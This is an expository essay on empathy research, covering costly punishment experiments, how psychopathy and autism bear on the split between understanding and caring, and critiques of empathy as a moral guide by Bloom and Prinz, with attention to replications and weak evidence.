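In 2004, Dominique de Quervain, Fehr and colleagues studied what people gain from punishing a cheat. About 15 men played a version of the trust game in which some partners kept all the money. The cheated man could then punish his partner. Depending on the round, he could pay to take money from his partner, take it for free, or punish only symbolically.

Punishment that hurt the partner activated the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, more than symbolic punishment did. Among men who imposed the maximum punishment when it was free, those with more caudate activity later paid more to punish when it had a cost. This suggests that people punish partly because they expect to find it satisfying.

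Parts of the striatum also responded when Harbaugh's participants gave money to a food bank. Activity there may show that someone wants an outcome, but it can't show whether the wish is kind.

### Upholding cooperation or taking revenge

Fehr and Simon Gächter called such behaviour altruistic punishment because the punisher pays and others benefit. In their 2002 experiment, groups of four could contribute to a common pool. Each unit a player contributed paid 0.4 units to every member, so the group gained 1.6 units in total but the contributor ended up 0.6 worse off. Contributions fell over time when players couldn't punish one another and rose when they could pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. The groups changed every round, so punishers couldn't profit from the better behaviour of the people they had punished.

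This is strong evidence that punishment can sustain cooperation, but the people punished aren't always cheats. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities and found that in some cities, players often punished those who had contributed more than they themselves had. Cooperation was lower where this was common.

Punishment can also benefit the group when the punisher only wants revenge. Private impunity games test the punisher's motive by making refusal useless as a punishment. A responder who refuses an offer loses his own share, while the proposer keeps his and never learns of the refusal. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, cite research in which people still often refused. They couldn't have been trying to teach the proposer a lesson. Aversion to inequality doesn't explain the refusals either,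 since refusing 2 while the proposer keeps 8 gives a utility of 0 − 8α, which is always worse than the 2 − 6α from accepting. These responders may have been angry or unwilling to take part in an unfair deal.

Other findings suggest mixed motives. According to Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues, people punish more when punishment can also deter future unfairness, but given the choice, they often prefer being compensated to taking revenge. Bystanders who punish on someone else's behalf have less reason to be angry. *Mentalizing in an economic games context is associated with enhanced activation* (Chang, Armaos and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which punishing on behalf of others more reliably involved the left TPJ, while punishing one's own mistreatment more reliably involved the anterior insula.

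Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues found that kidney donors refused unfair offers about as often as other people did. If refusing were a form of altruism, donors should do it more. The 16 donors and 28 other adults in the study each received 24 offers, worth 20%, 30% or 45% of the total. People who reported more everyday kindness, such as holding doors open, were more likely to refuse offers of 30%, but donors reported no more of this kindness than anyone else. Refusal may therefore have more to do with following social norms than with concern for others. A sample of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, so donors might still refuse somewhat more or less often than other people do.

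## What do psychopathy and autism show about understanding and caring?

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines callousness and a lack of guilt with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. Abigail Marsh places it at the opposite extreme from kidney donors. Psychologists also often contrast it with autism, saying that people with psychopathy understand others but don't care about them, while autistic people care about others but have difficulty understanding them. *The social and personality neuroscience of empathy for pain and touch* makes a version of this claim, describing people with psychopathy as having normal or even superior mentalizing but little sympathy, and theory of mind as weaker in autism.

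Studying one condition alone would provide little evidence that understanding and caring are separate. If people with psychopathy understood others but didn't care about them, caring might just be the more fragile ability, much as a bad back stops someone from lifting boxes before it stops him from walking. Finding a second group who cared about others but didn't understand them would rule this out. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of findings a double dissociation and treat it as evidence for two separate systems.

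### The Psychopathy Checklist

Most research on psychopathy in adult offenders uses the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare developed. An assessor interviews a prisoner, reads his records and gives him 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items, for a maximum of 40. The items cover manipulating people, for example through charm or lying, as well as shallow emotions, an impulsive way of life and a history of crime. American researchers usually require a score of at least 30 to classify someone as having psychopathy.

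"Callous/lack of empathy" is one of the items, so a finding that high scorers show less concern partly repeats the diagnosis. But the total score is a poor measure of concern, because only four items, worth eight points, make up the emotional part. A man could score zero on all four and still reach 32, which would count as psychopathy. Researchers who study children focus on the emotional part, which they call callous-unemotional traits, according to *The anatomy of empathy*.

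### Knowing what others think and what is wrong

In 1996, James Blair and colleagues gave prisoners stories about lies, jokes and bluffs and asked why the characters said what they did. Men with psychopathy explained the characters' motives about as well as the other prisoners did. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers note in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (2018) that most studies have found the same.

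Brain scans have complicated this account but not refuted it. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes a study by Catherine Sebastian and colleagues in which adolescents with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits answered questions about the feelings of cartoon characters. Their answers were normal, but their amygdala responded less than normal. The team measured activity over the whole trial, so the difference could come from a weak reaction to seeing the cartoon rather than from the reasoning that followed.

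It has been harder to test whether people with psychopathy know right from wrong. In 1995 Blair asked ten men with psychopathy and ten other offenders about moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people think hitting would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it, but talking would not. The men with psychopathy said both would still be wrong. They may have failed to see the difference, or wanted to look strict to people who could influence their release.

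In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 109 prisoners to pick out which acts on a list other people would consider wrong even without a rule against them. They told the prisoners how many such acts there were, so that nobody could look good by calling everything wrong. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the men sorted the acts, though men who scored higher on the emotional items did somewhat worse. People with psychopathy therefore seem to know most of what others consider wrong.

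### Blair's account of distress

Blair proposed that people with psychopathy lack an ordinary reaction to other people's distress. He took the idea from research on animals, in which a dog losing a fight bares its throat and its opponent stops attacking. In his account, a sad or frightened face has a similar effect on a child. If a boy hits his sister and she cries, her crying is unpleasant for him and interrupts what he is doing. After this happens several times, the thought of hitting her becomes unpleasant too. A child who doesn't react to crying never learns this, although he can still learn that adults disapprove of hitting.

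In 1997 Blair's team showed pictures to 18 men with psychopathy and 18 without it and measured how much they sweated. The men with psychopathy reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but normally to threatening pictures, such as a pointed gun. This result fits Blair's account better than the idea that people with psychopathy lack emotion in general. It doesn't show that weak reactions in childhood caused the men's behaviour, because a man who has often hurt people may have grown used to seeing distress.

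### Ability, attention or motivation

In 2013, Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues tested whether people with psychopathy can share others' feelings when asked to. They scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men watching films in which one hand caressed, hurt or pushed away another. The men first watched without instructions, and were later asked to feel what the people in the films felt. The researchers also did similar things to the men's own hands to find the brain regions that responded to their own experience.

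During the first viewing, these regions responded less in the offenders than in the other men. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* reports that the difference shrank when the offenders tried to empathise. So they seem able to produce much of the usual response but don't do so spontaneously. But these regions respond to many things besides shared feeling, as the research on pain showed, and the offenders may have followed the instruction without feeling any concern.

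Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) got less encouraging results in a larger study, *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*. They showed pictures of injuries to 121 prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more on the checklist. When these high scorers imagined the injury happening to themselves, the regions usually active in empathy for pain responded much as expected. When they imagined it happening to someone else, they didn't show the usual pattern of activity. Activity in the amygdala and insula was lower in men with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy.

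The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Meffert's team tested whether instructions reduced a gap, and a gap can shrink without disappearing. Decety's team also compared prisoners with other prisoners and used still pictures instead of films. But the Decety study is still a reason to doubt that telling offenders to imagine the victim will teach them empathy.

Drayton and colleagues looked for a similar difference between deliberate and automatic understanding in 106 male prisoners. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits* describes the task they used, in which a cartoon figure stands in a room with dots on the walls, some of which may be behind its back. People are slower to say how many dots the figure sees if they themselves see a different number. They are also slower to say how many dots *they* see if the figure sees a different number, although they have no reason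 to consider its view.

Prisoners with psychopathy could report the figure's view when asked, and their own view interfered with this as much as it did for anyone else. When they reported their own view, the figure's view interfered less than it did for others. Drayton and colleagues concluded that people with psychopathy can take another's perspective deliberately but don't do so automatically. *Thinking about Others' Minds* adds that this could make it easier to hurt people, because someone who doesn't think about his victims avoids the emotional consequences.

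The conclusion depends on what the dot task measures. Idalmis Santiesteban, Caroline Catmur and colleagues found in 2014 that an arrow slows people down about as much as a cartoon figure does. Nobody attributes beliefs to an arrow, so the figure may just direct attention to one side of the room. If so, Drayton's prisoners were less distracted by an irrelevant cue, and the result may have nothing to do with how they understand other minds.

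Two other studies support this reading. In 2010 Joseph Newman and colleagues measured how strongly 125 prisoners startled while they expected a possible electric shock. Men with psychopathy startled normally when their task required them to watch for the warning signal, but weakly when they had to concentrate on something else. In 2006 Mark Dadds and colleagues found that boys with callous-unemotional traits were poor at recognising fearful faces until someone told them to look at the eyes.

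If people with psychopathy can't respond to others, none of these instructions should help. If they don't notice others' emotions, telling them where to look should be enough. If they don't want to respond, they should respond more when they have something to gain. An instruction to empathise changes both what a man looks at and what he is trying to do, so Meffert's result doesn't show whether attention or motivation made the difference. Dadds's result is better evidence for attention, because telling a boy to look at someone's eyes gives him no reason to care about that person.

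The evidence therefore counts against a complete inability to recognise fear and suggests that the problem in at least some tasks is attention. But a boy who recognises fear once he looks at the eyes might still not mind causing it, and Dadds's team didn't test whether he would.

### Selective reporting of brain differences

Claims about the psychopathic brain have weaker support than most reviews suggest. In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) counted how often 38 studies of brain structure and 45 publications that reviewed such studies reported null results (no significant difference or correlation).

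| | Original studies | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All reported effects | 791 | 1,001 |
| Share that were null | 64% | 9% |
| Results for the amygdala | 13 | 116 |
| Share that were null | 46% | 3% |

The amygdala figures matter most because the region is central to Blair's later work. Four of the original results were reductions in volume, but one was an enlargement. Fifteen reviews recommended uses in criminal justice, such as judging responsibility or predicting crime, and all fifteen concluded that psychopathy has a basis in the brain. Only one of the 45 reviews reported the null results fully.

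Defenders of the brain research reasonably reply that a null result from a small study is weak evidence against a real difference. If the real difference were half a standard deviation, a study with 20 people in each group would miss it about two times in three. The literature could therefore contain as many null results as Jalava's team counted even if every effect studied were real and moderate. The team also left out research on children and scans of brain activity, which bear more directly on how people respond to distress.

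But this reply doesn't excuse the reviews, since readers can't allow for small samples if they never learn about the null results. It also doesn't explain why the amygdala was larger in one study and smaller in others. Scans of activity don't clearly support the claim either. Philip Deming and colleagues reviewed both kinds of scan for the amygdala in 2022 and found that most of the findings were null. The evidence that people with psychopathy respond weakly to distress is better than the evidence about which part of the brain is responsible.

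### The Sally-Anne task in autism

The autism side of the contrast began with a 1985 study in which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave the Sally-Anne task to 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 27 typically developing preschoolers. Twelve of the children with Down's syndrome (86%) and 23 of the preschoolers (85%) said that Sally would look in her basket, but only four of the autistic children (20%) did.

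The autistic children had higher mental ages than the other two groups, so a general learning difficulty doesn't explain their answers. The 16 who failed all pointed to where the marble really was, and they remembered where it had been at the start. Leslie and Laila Thaiss reported in 1992 that most autistic children could pass an equally hard version of the test that used photographs.

Baron-Cohen later called this difficulty "mindblindness", but the word doesn't fit the four children who passed. In 1995, Francesca Happé pooled data from several studies and found that typically developing children had a 50% chance of passing at a verbal mental age of about four, and autistic children at about nine. This looks more like a delay than an absence of the ability, and many autistic adults pass easily.

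Some researchers replied that these adults work out the answer by reasoning instead of seeing it at once. In 2009 Atsushi Senju and colleagues showed the film of the woman and the puppet bear to adults with Asperger's syndrome, then a separate diagnosis on the autism spectrum. The adults passed spoken false-belief tasks but didn't look towards the place where they should have expected the woman to search. The film has since failed to produce the expected looks even in typically developing toddlers, so this evidence is weak. If the finding were right, it would weaken the contrast with psychopathy, because autistic people would have intact deliberate mentalizing and reduced automatic mentalizing, just as Drayton's prisoners seemed to.

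### Whether autistic people share others' feelings

Results on affective empathy in autism have varied. *The Autism and Empathy Myth* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of 226 studies with more than 57,000 people. Autistic people had more difficulty with cognitive empathy, but a small difference in affective empathy disappeared in the best studies. The largest differences came from questionnaires such as the Empathy Quotient, which also include questions about social skills, so someone who finds small talk hard can get a low empathy score.

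*Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (2026) notes that some teams measure compassion, some personal distress and some a mixture, which may explain part of the disagreement. In *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism*, 57 autistic children scored higher on personal distress than 56 non-autistic children. A child who finds crying too upsetting may leave the room when someone cries, and so look indifferent.

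Studies of how people with autism respond to others' pain have also had mixed results. *The Current View on the Paradox of Pain in Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes one in which pictures of injured hands produced strong responses in the insula and cingulate cortex in people with and without autism, and the two groups' pupils were equally wide. Other studies found atypical responses in people with autism.

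At least one recent study, *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism*, found less affective empathy in autistic people. In the study, 34 autistic and 33 non-autistic people read short descriptions of emotional situations. The autistic group reported weaker feelings for a friend or stranger in the situation, but also weaker feelings when they imagined themselves in it. Someone who wouldn't be very upset to lose a job may not be very upset when a friend loses one. The difference may therefore have more to do with how strongly they feel emotions in general than with their attitude to other people.

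### Alexithymia

Geoffrey Bird and colleagues think many of the emotional difficulties people associate with autism come from alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. Alexithymia isn't part of the diagnosis of autism, but Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia (2019), in *Investigating alexithymia in autism*, pooled 15 studies and found it in about half of autistic people, compared with about 5% of others. Some other estimates for the general population are closer to 10%.

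Bird's team, which included Tania Singer, repeated the couples experiment in 2010 with autistic and non-autistic adults. According to *The alexithymic brain*, people with more alexithymia had a weaker anterior insula response to a partner's pain, whether or not they were autistic. *Emotional language processing in autism spectrum disorders* reports that autistic people without alexithymia responded normally. Researchers who didn't measure alexithymia would tend to find a weaker response in their autistic group and attribute it to autism.

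Alexithymia doesn't explain the whole difference. The hypothesis was never meant to cover reasoning about beliefs, and *Emoji Identification and Emoji Effects on Sentence Emotionality in ASD-Diagnosed Adults* cites work that links autism to differences in theory of mind and alexithymia to differences in empathy. The hypothesis should cover emotion recognition, but the results on that conflict. In the study of 57 autistic children, both autism and alexithymia contributed to difficulty recognising emotions. *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind* found that autistic traits in adolescents predicted such difficulty and that parent-rated alexithymia didn't account for it. Shah, Livingston and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Trait Autism is a Better Predictor of Empathy than Alexithymia* that autistic traits matter more.

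These studies mostly measure alexithymia with questionnaires, so people who have trouble identifying their feelings have to report how well they identify them. Parents can't easily see the problem either. The brain-scan result is stronger because it doesn't rely on self-report for both measures, but it came from a small sample. Alexithymia probably explains a good part of the difference in shared feeling and less of the difference in reading other people.

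### Misunderstanding in both directions

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, questioned in 2012 whether the difficulty lies in autistic people. When an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, both have failed to understand. Milton called this the double empathy problem and described it as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". Non-autistic people seldom notice their own failure because they mostly talk to other non-autistic people. When a conversation with an autistic person breaks down, they conclude that the autistic person is the cause.

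There is good evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people. *Overcoming the Double Empathy Problem Within Pairs of Autistic and Non-autistic Adults* cites studies in which non-autistic people recognised fewer autistic facial expressions, struggled to identify autistic people's mental states and overestimated how helpful they were being. *First Impressions Towards Autistic People* (2025), a meta-analysis, describes evidence that observers also tend to form worse first impressions of autistic people.

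Milton's idea also implies that the mismatch should disappear when two autistic people meet. The evidence for this is mixed. *Do you feel me?* describes a study in which autistic observers were just as poor as non-autistic observers at recognising autistic expressions in photographs, so those expressions may be harder for anyone to read. But *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of movement in which autistic observers predicted autistic people's actions better than non-autistic people's, and non-autistic observers did the reverse.

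### Passing a story down a chain

In 2020, Catherine Crompton's team provided the best-known support for Milton's idea by having people pass a story along a chain, each person telling it to the next. *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions* describes the design, which had 72 adults, with 24 in autistic chains, 24 in non-autistic chains and 24 in mixed chains. Autistic chains kept as many details as non-autistic ones, while mixed chains lost them faster.

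However, with eight people to a chain, there were only three chains of each type. People can pass on only what they have heard, so one forgetful person near the start lowers the score of everyone who follows. The original analysis treated the 72 scores as independent, which made the result look more certain than it was.

The 2025 follow-up was a registered report with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. In chains of six, they passed on a fictional story and a factual passage. Mixed chains did no worse than the others, in an analysis that accounted for links between people in the same chain. The data favoured a model without chain type by about 8 to 1 for the story and 125 to 1 for the factual passage.

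The main result of 2020 did not hold, but autistic people again passed information to one another about as well as non-autistic people did. The exception, which the team hadn't predicted, was that chains of autistic people lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than chains of non-autistic people (p = .042).

The team also asked people to rate their rapport. Ratings were highest in non-autistic chains. They were 36 points lower in mixed chains and 33 points lower in autistic chains, on a scale of 500. Crompton and colleagues nonetheless conclude that autistic and non-autistic people establish similar rapport within their own group. The 33-point gap doesn't fit that conclusion well, though it is small, at 7% of the scale.

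They suggest that their more varied sample hid the effect, because people in a chain also differed in age, gender and ethnicity. That is possible, but a mismatch that matters a great deal in daily life should still be detectable in a more varied sample. A better defence is that retelling a story tests memory and clear speech more than it tests whether people understand each other's feelings. The same point applies to the 2020 result.

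### Criticism of the double empathy problem

Lucy Livingston and colleagues make this objection more broadly in *The double empathy problem* (2024). They argue that researchers use the term "double empathy" for many different things, including rapport, liking and recognising emotions, and so can't derive clear predictions from it. They advise against using it in clinical practice until these problems are addressed.

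Bollen and van Grunsven (2025, *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*) reply that critics apply a double standard, because the standard view that autistic people lack empathy is no clearer. One review found 31 different conceptions of empathy in autism research. They also argue that many tests treat non-autistic behaviour, such as eye contact, as a sign of empathy. Someone who listens carefully while looking at the floor would then seem uninterested.

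Both replies are fair, but a third, from Bollen and van Grunsven, is less convincing. They say that difficulties between two autistic people don't necessarily contradict the theory, because autistic people grow up learning non-autistic norms and may hide their natural way of communicating. *All the workplace is a stage*, a 2026 paper on neurodivergent people at work, extends the theory in a similar way. If easy conversations between autistic people support the theory and difficult ones don't count against it, researchers can't test it. To make it testable, they would need to predict, for example, that pairs who hide their autistic traits less will understand each other better.

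### How far the contrast holds

Few studies have given both groups the same tasks. Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16 and found a double dissociation. Boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less concern for victims of aggression than a comparison group but took others' perspectives about as well. Autistic boys reported normal concern for victims but had difficulty taking others' perspectives.

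In *Dissecting empathy*, Patricia Lockwood and colleagues found the same pattern for milder traits in 110 adults. People with more psychopathic traits shared others' feelings less, and people with more autistic traits were worse at taking perspectives. According to the review *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, alexithymia was separately associated with less sharing of feelings. The review also describes a study of about 100 prisoners and 110 other men in which autistic and psychopathic traits did not correlate. This is evidence against the two conditions being opposite ends of one scale, because people with more of one should then have had less of the other.

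Brain scans show a less clear contrast between psychopathy and autism. *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* compared 19 offenders with strong psychopathic traits, 20 autistic men and 19 others as they saw and heard emotional expressions. Compared with the third group, the offenders had weaker responses to almost every expression in brain areas for movement and bodily sensation, and the autistic men had weaker responses to some. Assaf, Hyatt and colleagues (2013), in *Mentalizing and motivation neural function during social interactions in autism spectrum disorders*, scanned 13 autistic people playing dominoes. They had less activity than other players in both a mentalizing region and the nucleus accumbens when they thought their opponent was human, but not when it was a computer. Autism may therefore affect how rewarding social contact is as well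 as how people understand it, although enjoying a win against someone is different from caring about them.

Psychopathy and autism are good evidence that someone can understand others well and care little, and fairly good evidence that someone can care despite finding others hard to understand. They are weaker evidence that understanding and caring depend on separate brain systems, with a different one failing in each condition. People with psychopathy respond more normally when someone directs their attention, and autistic people's difficulties vary with alexithymia and perhaps with whom they are talking to. Most of the evidence about caring also comes from what people say they feel or how their brains respond. For example, Jones's team asked boys how they felt about victims of aggression, but not whether they would give anything up to help one.

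## Is empathy a reliable guide to moral action?

The psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz reject the idea that more empathy would make everyone behave better. Psychopathy seems to support that idea, because people with it tend to understand others but care little about them. Bloom and Prinz criticize affective empathy in particular, which Bloom called "parochial, narrow-minded, and innumerate" in a New Yorker article that HuffPost's *The Case Against the Case Against Empathy* quotes. He would rather people relied on compassion.

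### Empathy as a spotlight

In *Against Empathy*, a talk about his book of the same name, Bloom (2016) compares empathy to a spotlight. It makes people more likely to help whoever they focus on, but they may focus on the wrong person, and they can't focus on thousands at once. When Natalee Holloway, a young white American, disappeared in Aruba in 2005, US television networks gave her 18 times as much coverage as the mass killing in Darfur. Bloom also imagines a vaccine programme that saves many children but makes one girl fatally ill. He expects the public to demand that the programme end, because people can empathise with the girl's family but not with children who would otherwise have died.

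The Holloway case is loose evidence, since editors also like mysteries and stories about their own country. The vaccine case is hypothetical.

Prinz (2011), in an article also called *Against Empathy*, argues that people don't need empathy to make moral judgements. For example, they condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone's suffering. He also calls empathy "intrinsically biased", because it links two individuals and its function is probably to align the feelings of people who are close. People feel anger and guilt about kinds of action, so they can be outraged by a genocide without sharing each victim's terror. Prinz thinks concern also has advantages over empathy, since someone who empathises with a drug addict taking another dose may share her euphoria, while someone concerned about her will worry.

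Critics who call empathy biased assume that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a friend's. Some philosophers, such as Michael Slote, accept empathy's partiality as a proper part of morality. Prinz allows that favouring friends may be good but thinks empathy turns partiality into prejudice. Few people would defend a judge or an aid official who favoured the attractive or the familiar, so the critics' case is mainly about decisions in such roles. Their case depends on the factual claims that empathy causes these biases and that compassion avoids them.

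### Race and seen pain

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2009), in *Do You Feel My Pain?*, showed Chinese and white participants films of faces being pricked with a needle or touched with a cotton swab. According to *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias*, seeing the needle increased activity in the ACC and anterior insula when the face belonged to the participant's own racial group, but did not increase ACC activity when it belonged to the other group.

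Prinz describes this as white participants having more empathy for other white people, and Chinese participants for other Chinese people. That is another reverse inference. People may instead pay closer attention to the kinds of faces they know best, or read those faces more easily.

If the racial difference in neural responses to pain comes from seeing some people as "us", putting people in new groups should change it. *Racial Bias in Neural Response for Pain Is Modulated by Minimal Group* reports that assigning people to arbitrary teams did alter the difference. But *Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain* (Contreras-Huerta, Baker and colleagues, 2013), which also used arbitrary teams, found that it persisted.

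### Football fans and rivals

In 2010, Grit Hein, Tania Singer and colleagues had male football fans watch a supporter of their own team and a supporter of a rival team receive painful shocks. The fans could then reduce the other man's pain by taking some of it themselves. *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* reports that the anterior insula responded more to a fellow fan's pain than to a rival's, and that men with a larger difference in this response were more willing to share a fellow fan's pain than a rival's. When the rival was in pain, activity rose in the ventral striatum, and men with more activity in its nucleus accumbens were less likely to help him.

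Bloom tells his audience that areas associated with pleasure became active when the rival suffered. The nucleus accumbens, one of these areas, also responds when people give to charity, so its activity alone doesn't show enjoyment. In this study, its activity was at least correlated with a low opinion of the rival and a refusal to help.

Mina Cikara and colleagues have better evidence of pleasure because they asked participants to report it. In 2011 they scanned 18 devoted fans of rival baseball teams, the Boston Red Sox and the New York Yankees. The fans reported pleasure when the rival team failed, even against a third team, and their ventral striatum became more active. Those with a larger response in this region also said they would be more likely to heckle or hit a rival fan. However, the fans were watching failures in a game rather than injuries, and saying they might hit someone doesn't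 show that they would.

*Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats* reports that when rats were tested on helping a trapped rat, their frontal and insular cortices were active whichever strain the trapped rat belonged to. The striatum was active only when the trapped rat was from a familiar strain, and activity in the nucleus accumbens correlated with helping. Rats may therefore react to an outsider's distress but lack the motivation to act on it. If human group bias is similar, teaching people to share outsiders' pain would not be enough to make them help.

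### When an outsider helps

Group bias can change after a few helpful acts. In 2016 Hein's team arranged for people to receive costly help that spared them pain, some from a member of their own group and others from a member of an out-group. People didn't expect help from the out-group member, so it produced a prediction error in the anterior insula. The larger this error, the more their insula later responded to the pain of a different member of the same out-group.

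This is evidence against Prinz's view that the bias is built into empathy, because people seem to learn some of it from their expectations about who will be kind. But the experiment measured brain responses shortly after a few staged favours, which may do little to counter years of hostility.

### The gap between groups

In a 2017 study, Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe tested whether people who are more empathic in general are also kinder to outsiders, surveying Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees and Greeks about Germans. People who felt more empathy for the other group were more willing to help it and less willing to accept harm to it, while those who felt more empathy for their own group showed the opposite pattern. Both results held after the team controlled for general empathic concern.

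If one woman scores 65 for empathy with each group, and another scores 90 for her own group and 40 for the other, their totals are the same, but we should expect the second woman to be more hostile to the other group. The surveys can't show whether the gap in empathy or the hostility came first, because people who already dislike a group may stop empathising with it.

Bloom reports a similar result from his own laboratory. Participants read an invented account of journalists being kidnapped and killed in Egypt or Kenya, and the more empathic participants favoured a more aggressive American response. In Scientific American's *The Good and Bad of Empathy*, Bruneau warned that attempts to teach empathy in conflicts need testing in case they backfire. An appeal that makes people feel more for victims on their own side could widen the gap between their empathy for that side and for the other.

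### The girl on the waiting list

Batson's experiments with Elaine suggest that people sometimes help for another's sake. In 1995 his team showed that the same motive can make people unfair. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a dying child on a waiting list for treatment that would ease her suffering. They could move her ahead of other children who had waited longer or needed the treatment more. About a third of those asked to listen objectively moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt.

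In a companion experiment, participants who favoured someone they felt empathy for agreed that this was less fair and less moral than treating everyone alike. Their empathy had outweighed their view of what was right without changing it.

Bloom and Prinz both cite the waiting-list study as evidence against empathy. But Batson uses "empathy" to mean mainly sympathy and tenderness, which is compassion, and the article's subtitle refers to a conflict between compassion and justice. Imagining Sheri's feelings may also have led participants to share her distress, so the experiment can't separate the effects of compassion from those of shared distress. The study is at least as much a reason for caution about compassion, which Bloom recommends, as about the empathy he rejects.

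### One named victim

The claim that a single victim attracts too much help comes largely from experiments on charity. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) let people donate some of the $5 they had just earned. People who read about Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.17.

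Other participants first learned that people tend to give more to an identified victim. They then gave an average of $1.36 when shown Rokia and $1.26 when shown statistics. The lesson removed most of the inconsistency by making people less generous to Rokia, without making them noticeably more generous to anyone else. With groups of equal size, total donations would have fallen by about a third. This looked like a serious problem for the hope that careful thought will make a biased feeling fair.

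In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the work by Small and colleagues and didn't find the effect. Whether the victim was identified explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, with a 95% confidence interval up to 0.3%. For two groups of equal size, that upper limit is a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations. The donations were hypothetical, so the result doesn't rule out an effect when people give real money. But in a 2016 meta-analysis, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley had already found an average correlation of only .05.

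Bloom also says that people care more about one person than about eight if they see the one as an individual. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported in 2005 that a single, identified victim attracted the most help. A preregistered replication of one of their experiments with 2,003 Americans found no support for this. Charities may still be right to use photographs of one child, but the effect is too small or too unreliable to add much to the case against empathy.

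### Insensitivity to numbers

People can overlook the number of victims without preferring one victim to many. Maier's team suggests that their participants did this, giving about the same amount however many people needed help.

In a well-known 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds.

| Birds saved | Average payment | Payment per bird |
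|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

People may have pictured one oil-soaked bird in each case and paid according to their reaction to that picture, which would fit the spotlight account. Or they may have paid roughly what they thought was a decent contribution to wildlife. If so, empathy didn't cause the insensitivity, and removing it wouldn't help.

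Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne proposed in 2011 that people sometimes suppress compassion for large groups because they expect it to be costly or overwhelming. Participants who saw eight children from Darfur felt less compassion than those who saw one, but only if they expected to be asked for a donation. In another experiment, participants felt less compassion for the larger group when they tried to suppress their emotions, but not when they let themselves feel them.

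If this is right, people could feel for many victims but avoid doing so when it would cost them money. The explanation is plausible, but the effect it explains has since proved hard to reproduce, so the explanation needs a large test of its own. It also concerns compassion. Prinz says people can be concerned for groups as well as individuals, but these experiments suggest they often choose not to be.

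### Choosing whom to feel for

Jamil Zaki, a psychologist who has debated Bloom in print, argues that people regulate empathy to suit their goals. They avoid it when it might hurt, cost money or weaken them in a competition, and seek it when they want to get close to someone. In a 1994 experiment by Laura Shaw, Batson and Matthew Todd, people chose between an emotional and a factual version of a homeless man's appeal. They were less likely to choose the emotional version if they knew they would be asked for time-consuming help. Zaki thinks many failures of empathy are failures of motivation, and that people can direct empathy more widely if they want to. Weisz and Cikara, in *Strategic Regulation of Empathy*, likewise treat empathy as something people can adjust.

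Philosophers have a similar reply that goes back to David Hume, who noticed that people sympathise more with their compatriots but approve equally of the same virtue in China and in England. He argued that they correct their feelings by taking a "general point of view". Prinz calls this bad psychology, because people rarely take such a view. *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment* (Kauppinen, 2013) defends a version of Hume's answer in which moral judgement depends on regulated empathy, not on first reactions.

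Bloom doubts that empathy can extend to experiences very different from one's own. He says that as a white man he can't really know what it is like to be a black child who fears the police, and that it would be arrogant to assume he could. He would rather listen to what such people say and then apply principles of justice. This avoids the error of assuming he understands their experience, but someone who never tries to imagine another's position may not know which questions to ask.

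Zaki's and Kauppinen's replies also support part of the critics' case. If people have to reflect to decide who deserves their empathy, then reflection guides their actions, while empathy provides the motive. The replies answer the claim that people should get rid of empathy well, but are weaker against the claim that people shouldn't use it to decide whom to help.

### What would replace it

Reasoning alone can't supply the motive. Someone can calculate that a malaria programme saves more lives than a local hospital wing and still donate to neither. Bloom accepts this point and credits it to Hume. His 2017 article *Empathy and Its Discontents* calls compassion "a better prod to moral action". In 2016 he, Matthew Jordan and Dorsa Amir found that people's self-rated concern predicted more prosocial behaviour, while their tendency to catch others' feelings either predicted less prosocial behaviour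 or didn't predict it at all. Bloom also relies on training studies by Singer's group.

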